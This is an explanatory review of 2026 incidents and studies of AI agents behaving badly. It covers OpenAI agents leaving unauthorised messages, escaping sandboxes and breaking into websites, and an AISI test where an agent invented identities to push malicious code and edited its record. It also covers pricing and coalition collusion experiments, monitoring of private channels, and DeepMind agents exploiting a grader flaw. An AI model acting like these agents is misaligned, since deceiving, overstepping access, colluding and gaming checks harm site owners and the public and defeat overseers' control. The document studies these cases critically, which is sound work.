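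Changing names would not have protected the posts either, because the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order by title, regardless of who wrote them. An investigator could not tell from the number of names whether an agent was evading a ban, and would need to find one run that lost access under its first name and continued under a second.

Some agents took an interest in the moderators' identities. collusion.wiki lists impersonation of site moderators among the things the agents did. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* more cautiously describes posts that shared possible ways to impersonate them. Posing as a moderator is clearly deceptive, but signing a post with a new name isn't necessarily.

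### Whether these were the agents that attacked Hugging Face

The early evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. Their names were only a clue, since an agent can call itself anything. About 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSEWiki came from addresses at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. Visits from OpenAI's own addresses around the time of the stop pointed to the company more specifically. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were responsible.

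According to TechSpot, OpenAI also says that the activity was separate from the Hugging Face attack, and collusion.wiki describes this as probable. The researchers' main reason, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026), is that OpenAI had allowed the wiki agents to browse the web, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face first had to escape a sandbox. The tasks were also different.

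Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, report that Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI oversight, later found attacks on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and on Data USA, a site that collects US government statistics. Transluce said it could directly connect both attacks to the group of agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. Agents on the wiki were trying to find statistics that these two organisations supplied.

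The two findings conflict less if "separate" means separate runs. The wiki agents had almost certainly stopped before the July board opened, because each of their runs lasted less than an hour and nearly all the posts date from before 22 June. But OpenAI could have used the same model for both groups, or trained one model on both kinds of task. None of these accounts identifies the model behind the wiki posts. If it was the internal research model or a related one, the wiki would be further evidence that this model tended to improvise message boards wherever it could.

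The agents' chains of thought could help settle this. They could also show whether an agent thought it was breaking a rule when it posted and whether it expected a person to read the wiki. OpenAI holds these records, and METR's (2026) review of the July board does not cover them.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI confirmed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters reported it. According to Reuters' sources, company officials had known for weeks, and colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted some investigators who wanted to look further. Willison quotes the company's denial: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." He found it hard to see why anyone would cover up something visible on dozens of public websites.

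If OpenAI did stop the agents on 22 June, someone there knew about the wiki more than two months before the public did. The officials may have learned of it much later than that person, as happened with the first board.

OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developer's intentions, rather than as a security breach. SiliconANGLE reported that the company considered the activity similar to behaviour it had already described in its research, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had affected the security of two companies. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI conceded that its practices for disclosing misalignment "need to expand". It also promised a new framework for reporting such incidents.

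The distinction has some basis, since the agents posted on a site that anyone could edit, but it also left a gap in the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. OpenAI still sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived.

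### More sites and a longer period

Within days, other people had found similar messages on other sites. Satter and Seetharaman's Reuters article of 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the findings of six investigators or groups. Everyone they spoke to agreed that agents had used more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23.

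The sites included a wiki for a high school chemistry class, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners run by two universities. Agents made close to 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman judged that the activity fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

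Investigators mostly identified the agents by matching text or usernames to those on DSEWiki, or by looking for questions about the same obscure statistics. A long identical string posted at about the same time is good evidence of a link, but a shared topic is much weaker evidence. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the finds were a handful of posts, and that nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at the time.

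OpenAI told Reuters that its wider review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That figure covers a broad range of activity and is not a count of break-ins or message boards.

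Some other activity was more serious than leaving messages. In September the Australian government disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into an agency holding data from Medicare, the country's public health scheme. Transluce found what it called strong evidence of attempted hacking by OpenAI's agents as early as March. It also found evidence of similar activity until at least 16 September, after OpenAI had announced stricter controls on 18 August.

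If the March evidence is right, agents were getting around their limits well before the first board existed. The September activity suggests that OpenAI's new controls had not stopped them. It doesn't show that the same agents came back, since new runs could have tried the same thing independently.

Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported on an investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, the document behind that report, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining publicly available data. They found that agents researching health, trade and university statistics had used outside services to get around their sandbox and had reached several websites that organisations were still testing. As far as the investigators know, all the data the agents obtained from these test sites was already public. Elsewhere, they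 found attempts to reach non-public files but no evidence that these had succeeded.

In *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, Smalley (2026) reports 55 targeted sites and notes that no outside expert had yet confirmed the findings. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity involved routine research.

The investigation received the most attention for its evidence of concealment. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) treats concealment as established in its headline, but the article says Asymmetric could not tell whether the agents meant to hide anything. Agents had opened private accounts on a website analysis service, which kept their searches out of public view, and had created temporary email inboxes, one of which would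 delete itself after 48 hours.

Both have an ordinary explanation. An agent creating an account needs an address to receive the confirmation email, and a disposable inbox is a quick way to get one. But Majid and colleagues say the missing records make it impossible to rule out, from public information alone, that agents reached sensitive data. As with the wiki, an investigator would need the chains of thought to know whether the agents wanted the records to disappear.

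### Anthropic's agents in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported clearer evidence of deception, mainly by a model from another developer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, so these agents did not have to escape from a sandbox.

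In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two developers because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

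In this case, unlike on the German wiki, an agent used different names to deceive people. It also tried to hide its actions from a human reader. The July board's investigators found only a few weak examples of such concealment. AISI reports that the agent considered taking a new identity after the challenge, but does not report that it lost its access and returned under a new identity.

In the same exercise, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. AISI had not revoked any agent's access in between, so the later agents benefited from earlier work but did not get around a revocation. After a security alert on 28 July, AISI ended every run within an hour and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left.

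The test setup partly explains the behaviour. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, much as the agents taking ExploitGym faced impossible tasks. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid targeting real people. AISI is also unsure when they understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

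AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. OpenAI blames its collaboration tool for its agents' habit of contacting each other, which is the explanation given for the first board. That tool cannot explain the messages an Anthropic model left on GitHub, although Anthropic may have trained its models to cooperate in some other way.

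## Moltbook and the problem of human authorship

Six months before the public heard about OpenAI's message boards, many people had come to believe that AI agents were organising themselves because of another forum, Moltbook. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where only AI agents could post, comment and vote while people watched. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of its network.

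Some of the posts were alarming. Accounts founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and urged one another to invent an encrypted language. The Daily Dot quoted Elon Musk as calling this "just the very early stages of the singularity."

Owners sent their agents to Moltbook, a public site, so the agents were not escaping any controls by using it. The posts would be evidence of a plot only if agents had come up with them on their own, and readers could not tell that from an account's label.

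### What makes an agent post

Most agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how such an agent joined. The owner installed a file from Moltbook with instructions for the agent to add the site to its "heartbeat", a timer that regularly wakes it. At each heartbeat, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

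The owner could also write a file describing the agent's personality. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this file mattered by running thirteen of their own agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer woke each agent about 400 times. Four of the agents differed from a standard one only in their personality files. The one told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one told to explain things averaged 261. An agent built to argue used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the standard agent.

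Nobody at Columbia University, where the experiment took place, wrote those posts, but the researchers had largely decided what the posts would be like. Each personality had only one agent, so chance may explain the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 9 and 261 words.

Moltbook's own instructions had a similar effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of these instructions with the agents' behaviour before and after each change. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions in that period fell from 33 to 4. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. The phrase "my human", which many readers found eerie, also appeared in the instructions.

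An agent can therefore post without anyone prompting it at that moment and still be following a person's plan. OpenClaw agents can also rewrite their own personality files if their owners allow it, which makes it harder to tell where an idea came from.

### People behind the accounts

People could post on Moltbook without an agent. Reece Rogers, a WIRED journalist, did so by copying the commands that agents used. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, said in NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* that the site's open interface made this possible, and that his own agent had registered hundreds of thousands of accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents, and no check to tell a real AI from a simple script.

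People were behind several famous posts. One user published screenshots showing that he had told his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher traced two of the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication to people marketing AI messaging products. MIT Technology Review found that people posing as agents had written some of the most widely shared posts, as summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*. *When Agents Talk* (2026) also describes people bypassing the site's checks to run large spam campaigns.

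It is harder to say how common this was. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to exactly one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and one person can open many accounts. Wiz also counted all registered agents, including those not linked to an X account. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told Fortune (2026) that the content was a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a topic that a person had chosen, which is probably the safest description.

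### Separating people from schedules

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to measure the mix of human-prompted and autonomous posts from their timing. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, because its heartbeat activated it about every four hours, while a person would prompt an agent at irregular times.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with three gaps of an hour and one of 21 hours scores about 1.4. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

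By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted press attention and compared how common each theme was before and after the site's shutdown, which began on 31 January.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
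|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Could not classify | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Could not classify | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account. This result is useful but limited, because the timing was inconclusive for two of the six themes. The themes' declines are also hard to interpret. "My human" declined more than Crustafarianism did, although Li attributes that theme to the site's instructions rather than to people. A theme can evidently become rarer for reasons other than its human authors leaving, and internet crazes usually fade anyway.

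Li's most striking evidence of manipulation comes from four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those collected in the first part of the study. They posted nearly all of these comments on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script working through a list. Li concluded that one person controlled all four accounts, but also found their comments unusually varied, which is evidence against a single operator.

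The four accounts flooded the site for a day, but they probably did not write 32% of all its comments over the full two weeks. Li collected 447,043 of the roughly 3.86 million comments from that period. The four accounts' known comments make up 3.4% of the 3.86 million, although they may have written others that Li missed.

### Whether the timing test works

Irregular timing is poor evidence that a person controls an account. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study and found that 99 of them had irregular timing, though they were plainly automated. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. These accounts posted in rapid bursts and then went quiet. The comparison with Li is not exact, since Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and set a lower threshold for irregularity, but their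 results still show that software can be as erratic as a person.

An agent that follows its schedule perfectly can also fail Li's test. One that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, would score about 0.7 and count as mixed. Moltbook also changed its instructions on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study, so that agents checked in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that posted every four hours for a day and then every half hour for a day would score about 1.2, and Li would class it as human-influenced.

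Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is independent either, because the test detects schedules, and a person can schedule an agent whose behavior they have shaped. Wilson and colleagues' agents ran on a timer, but each followed a personality that the researchers had written.

Li acknowledges having no accounts of known authorship on which to check the method. The timing classes were also almost unrelated to signs of human influence in the text. Li completed the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors might remain.

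Later work supports Li's general conclusion more than it supports the percentages. *When Agents Talk* compares Moltbook's agents to programmable personas whose owners decide what they believe and discuss, but acknowledges that some owners give them more freedom. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how accounts wrote about AI identity, says its researchers had not confirmed that the accounts were non-human.

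### Who came back after the shutdown

Li relied mainly on the shutdown to validate the timing test. Security researchers had discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database, including the keys that controlled its agents. The operators took the site offline on 31 January to fix this and cancelled every agent's key. According to Li, owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand.

Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The source of the 36.9% figure is unclear, because elsewhere in the study irregular accounts make up 54.8% of those Li could classify.

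A more serious weakness is that the shutdown itself could raise an account's score. Any account that posted before and after it has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record. Ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 give a score of 1.5, so an agent that was perfectly regular apart from the shutdown would look human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not this one, and if it stayed in, the test was partly circular.

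The dates are also inconsistent with a 44-hour closure. Li dates the closure to 17:35 UTC on 31 January and the restart to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, almost 68 hours later. A 44-hour closure would have ended on 2 February, and Li's data include 101 comments from the four high-volume accounts that day. If the site did reopen on 2 February, Li's "first six hours" may have started a day late and missed the accounts that returned first.

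The order of return is uncertain, because the study also contradicts itself on this point. Another passage says that agents on a schedule "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", and reports that 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, up from 9.2% around the time of the closure. That calculation used windows of only three days, which give accounts less time to reveal any irregularity.

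The cause of the return is much clearer. The shutdown deleted nothing on the owners' computers. Each agent's personality file, memory and timer were still there, so it needed only a working key and a site to connect to before its timer would wake it as before. Owners who wanted their agents back reconnected them, and agents whose owners had lost interest presumably did not return.

This differs from what happened at OpenAI, where nobody meant to let the agents have their message board back. Moltbook's operators closed the site to everyone to repair it, then invited everyone back. An account that reappeared with its old name and personality had some continuity, which its owner had preserved. Neither Li's study nor the later ones describe an agent that overcame the loss of its key against the wishes of its owner or the site's operators.

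### Evidence of real coordination

The best evidence of shared conventions comes from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month. It found that agents adopted the norms of particular communities on the site and objected when others broke them, sometimes in communities other than their own. The differences between communities matter because a checklist that every agent downloads would tend to make them all behave alike.

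Zerhoudi and colleagues report bleaker results. They found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to comment under their own posts, and 85.6% of the discussions that received comments contained no reply to any comment. Their software classed only 0.01% of the relations between messages as disagreement. The software was trained on human debates, so it may have missed the ways agents object, but if that figure is even roughly right, open enforcement of norms must have been rare.

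*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook and found that activity and popularity followed many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. These patterns, such as a few accounts posting most of the material and old posts losing attention, do not require anyone to cooperate. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether Moltbook was a thin imitation of human conversation or whether agents' social behaviour, if it exists, looks different from that of humans.

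Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for agents doing useful work together. They selected 164 discussions, out of 60,045 technical ones, in which at least three agents exchanged five or more comments over at least half an hour. Eleven of the 164 (6.7%) met their standard for success. On average, the collaborative discussions scored considerably worse than comparable ones involving a single agent.

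The standard was harsh because discussions earned up to 70% of their score for containing computer code, formatting it validly and testing it. Agents that solved a problem entirely in words could score no more than 0.3, and the threshold was 0.5. Yee and Koh also warn that groups may have gathered around harder problems. Even so, very few discussions qualified as collaboration in the first place. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for governing societies of agents, calls the evidence of social behaviour on Moltbook "real but preliminary" and interprets the 6.7% as a sign of some coordination that is not yet reliable.

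Beltoft and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages for agents, some to reduce computing costs and others to evade human oversight. So the "secret language" posts were more than a few faked screenshots. But proposing a language is much easier than getting other agents to use it, and an agent's owner could have asked for any of the proposals.

None of these studies limited its analysis to accounts known to be free of human direction, so they show what accounts did but are only indirect evidence of what agents would do if left alone. On OpenAI's July board, by contrast, investigators could match messages to the runs that produced them.

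### Moltbook after the excitement

Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a peak of 33,790 active agents on 11 February, followed by a steady decline, so Li was premature in writing that the site had largely wound down by 6 February. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had stopped by early March.

In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle meant to keep people out, written in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person. Anyone could get around it by giving it to an AI. In the week after the site began requiring the puzzle for new posts, the share of posts marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other accounts at the same time, so the puzzle did not necessarily cause the increase, but it did not solve the problem.

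Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook on 10 March. By 6 June the site claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them "human-verified". The label means that a person has claimed the agent as theirs, but it doesn't show whether the person or the agent thought of a post.

The welcome page of 1F916, a newer forum for agents, is more explicit that humans can post. The forum has no accounts or logins and identifies each agent by a cryptographic key. The page, as the writer Howard Rheingold quoted it in August, tells human visitors that "nothing at the door stops you from posting by hand" (Rheingold, 2026).

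## Experiments on collusion between agents

The investigators of the July board could not rerun the week without the board, but experimenters can make that kind of comparison. They know what goals the agents have and which channels they can use, and they change one thing for some of the agents. If agents with a private channel start to favour one another, and otherwise identical agents without one don't, the channel is probably the reason.

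Experimenters can also build in the behaviour they are looking for. In September 2026 the blogger snats tried to reproduce the self-organisation at OpenAI by placing five GPT-5.6 agents in a shared folder (*The agents, they just want to talk*). Snats prompted them to live as long as possible on a limited supply of tokens (the fragments of text a model writes) and to watch for tasks, which never came. The agents soon began leaving each other notes, and snats concluded that models "really just want to talk with each other".

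But the prompt included an instruction to use the folder "to leave observations, questions, or useful updates". There was no comparison group without this instruction, so the notes are evidence of little more than that the agents followed it. The thefts in a second session are more informative. A programming mistake let agents take tokens from one another's budgets as well as from a common pool, and nobody had told them this was possible. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another, which had started with 2,000. Even here, the agents had a good reason to steal, because tokens were scarce and the prompt included an order to survive.

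### Sellers that kept prices high without talking

The earliest experiments on collusion between language models tested whether agents running rival firms would charge more than they would if they competed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set the prices of rival products over 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. They settled on prices above the competitive level, where neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone.

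Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither suggested cooperating with the rival. The first also warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the second mentioned risky or aggressive options and noted that a lower price usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, and combined profits came close to those of a monopoly. A prompt can therefore push agents towards high prices without mentioning collusion.

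To find out why, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' reasoning alone, because the researchers changed the reasoning rather than only reading it. In the August 2026 version of the study, they report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

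Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, looked for market division, in which rivals avoid competing by taking separate parts of the market. In each of 50 rounds, two firms each decided how much of two products to make. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the firms' total output of it. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs.

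These costs would lead to some specialisation even under competition. The firm with the lower cost would make about 47 units of a product and its rival about 27, or roughly 36% of that market. In the run that Lin and colleagues present as a textbook case, two agents running GPT-4.1 went much further and ended up with one product each. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of the competitive level. The study covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Many of them divided the markets, but only a few restricted output at buyers' expense.

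The prompt made leaving a market an obvious option by telling each agent that producing very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if this raised profit. It did not suggest staying out afterwards. Lin and colleagues say that agents never re-entered a market they had left, although returning would have been profitable in the short run, and treat this as a sign of tacit coordination. However, their appendix includes a quote from a Claude agent that was considering a return.

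Newer models also divide markets. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) set out to replicate this experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. Without any rules against collusion, half of the 90 runs fell into their most severe category of market division. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably help. When an automated system monitored the market and fined the firms, the share of severe cases fell to 5.6%.

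The prices AI agents charge depend heavily on how many are competing and whether they all aim for long-term profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents running DeepSeek-R1 and aiming for long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price, but five such agents charged only 3% more. Pairing an agent that aimed for long-term profit with one that cared only about immediate profit reduced the margin to 10%. The paper also reports that agents running GPT-5-mini responded to a prompt telling them to avoid collusion, so a written ban can sometimes help.

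*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports that five agents running GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level. It attributes this to intentional tacit collusion, partly because firms that always chose their best response to their rivals would have reached the competitive outcome within six steps. That calculation shows that the competitive outcome was reachable, but agents with no shared aim could also have failed to reach it.

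The sellers in these studies had no way to talk to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case in which agents could exchange messages, from a February 2026 report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. This is more like the July board than silent pricing is, because an agent openly asked others to cooperate. But sellers who have to maximise profit already have a reason to keep prices high, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether agents would form an alliance inside a team that is supposed to share one goal.

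### How Colosseum measures collusion

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), released in February and revised after the July incident, studies that kind of team. In one of its three simulated workplaces, agents act for software engineers who claim tasks from a shared list. Each agent knows its own skills and available hours. The agents discuss the list for several rounds, and then each claims at most one task. The team earns more when its members complete important tasks at low cost and no two of them claim the same task.

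Every possible set of choices has a score, so the researchers can calculate what the team lost. Let F be the team's total reward, x* the choices the team makes when it works as intended, and x the choices it makes when a group of two or more agents has coordinated. The group is "Δ-collusive", for some positive number Δ, if:

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

This means the group has made the team's outcome at least Δ worse. x* is defined as the best possible set of choices, but in practice Nakamura and colleagues use the outcome of a team without collusion instead.

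A loss to the team does not show who gained from it, so they also calculate each agent's regret:

regret = best reward the agent could have received − reward it received

The calculation holds everyone else's choices fixed. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average regret of those inside it. In this invented example, W and X form the group:

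| Agent | Reward received | Best reward available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (in the group) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| X (in the group) | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The average regret is 1 inside the group and 3 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 2. The team earned 24 in total, so if a comparison team earned 28, the group reduced its team's total by 4. If W and X already had an advantage of 0.5 in the comparison team, coordination added only 1.5 of the 2.

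Neither figure measures intent. Two agents could score well by luck or by making better decisions than the other agents. The researchers therefore need many runs and a comparison with the same team when no pair can coordinate in private.

### More collusion in talk than in action

In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues compared teams with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They tested 19 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi. The researchers supplied the channel, so the test cannot show whether agents would create one themselves. But every agent kept the same cooperative prompt, and nobody told the pair to collude or hide anything. In another condition, the researchers told the pair to act as a secret coalition and maximise their own combined reward.

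Another model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear collusion that was central to the discussion).

| Change from the team without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

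According to the study's summary, most models showed a propensity to collude once they had a private channel. This refers to 11 of 19 models, but about half would show some increase by chance even if the channel had no effect. In the statistical test in the appendix, the coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The interval includes zero, so there is no good evidence that the channel changed what the agents did on average. The collusion rating rose by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so the channel did reliably change what the agents wrote.

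GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. When Nakamura and colleagues increased its paired runs from 10 to 50, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they picked this model because its result already looked high, and the most striking of 19 results is usually due partly to luck. They call the finding exploratory.

Even the increase in collusive talk may be partly ordinary teamwork. In a sample message from a pair with no instruction to collude, one agent claims an important task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take another so they can cover more ground, much as a helpful colleague would. On one of the rating scales, a score of 2 meant mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point is hard to interpret. The researchers had three people rate 36 transcripts and found that the model's ratings agreed with theirs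 about as well as theirs agreed with each other. This supports using the model's ratings to estimate human opinion, but people can also suspect collusion when two colleagues are only planning in private.

The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. Giving some pairs a second channel that the whole team could read could help separate the two.

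Agents sometimes talked about colluding without managing to do it, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents running Kimi K2 gained no significant advantage from an instruction to collude, even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else. Better tasks were available, but the agents did not take them. Instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation produced a smaller advantage than a simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward. A leading prompt can evidently make agents write many plans to collude without making them better at carrying them out.

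A group's success also depended on its agents' roles. In a simulated hospital, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups made up only of department agents. The researchers assigned the groups their harmful objectives, so the result doesn't show whether agents would choose to pursue such objectives themselves.

Monitoring the channel worked well when the researchers knew where it was. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, a monitor read the private messages and reported any coalition to the whole team, and the average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that partners can sometimes identify each other on a public channel through messages too vague for a monitor to be sure about.

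### Cheating and protest among 100 mathematics agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that produced cheating its designers had not planned. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the six researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate. They gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. In the prompt, they prohibited cheating and warned that it would receive zero credit.

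The researchers gave the agents a public bulletin board and private messages, so the agents did not need to improvise a message board. The researchers also set up a shared library that automatically published every proof the grader accepted.

In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw that made the grader accept worthless proofs. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to "solve" the remaining 34. The method spread mostly through the library, where agents browsing for useful techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they had passed and copied the method into their own notes. Later, agents also shared the method in messages, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*.

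Of the 100 agents, nine cheated without hesitation, five refused at first but then joined in, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed what was happening. The 14% in The Next Web's headline is a share of all the agents, including those that never faced the choice. Among the 38 that did notice, 14 cheated (37%) and 24 objected (63%).

The contest rewarded cheating because each problem closed as soon as one agent had submitted an accepted proof, so a cheating agent could close a problem while an honest one was still working on it. Some agents also saw that others had cheated without being punished, and one concluded that the threat in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". The researchers had unintentionally supplied a faulty grader, a race to submit first and a library that displayed successful cheats. But they had not suggested using the grader's flaw, and the agents that used it violated an explicit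 prohibition.

The protests were just as spontaneous. An agent called prover-beta warned three others, filed bug reports and said it would stop proving theorems until somebody restored integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Some agents that cheated also reported the flaw and proposed repairs. The reports went to a feedback address that the agents believed reached the organisers, but nobody was reading it during the run. The protests did not stop the cheating because the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it.

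No agent on the July board told a person what was going on. The DeepMind agents had a clear prohibition to cite and an address for complaints, which may explain much of the difference. But the two groups also used different models and worked on different tasks. A fair test would give the address to only some groups of otherwise identical agents and compare how many reported the flaw.

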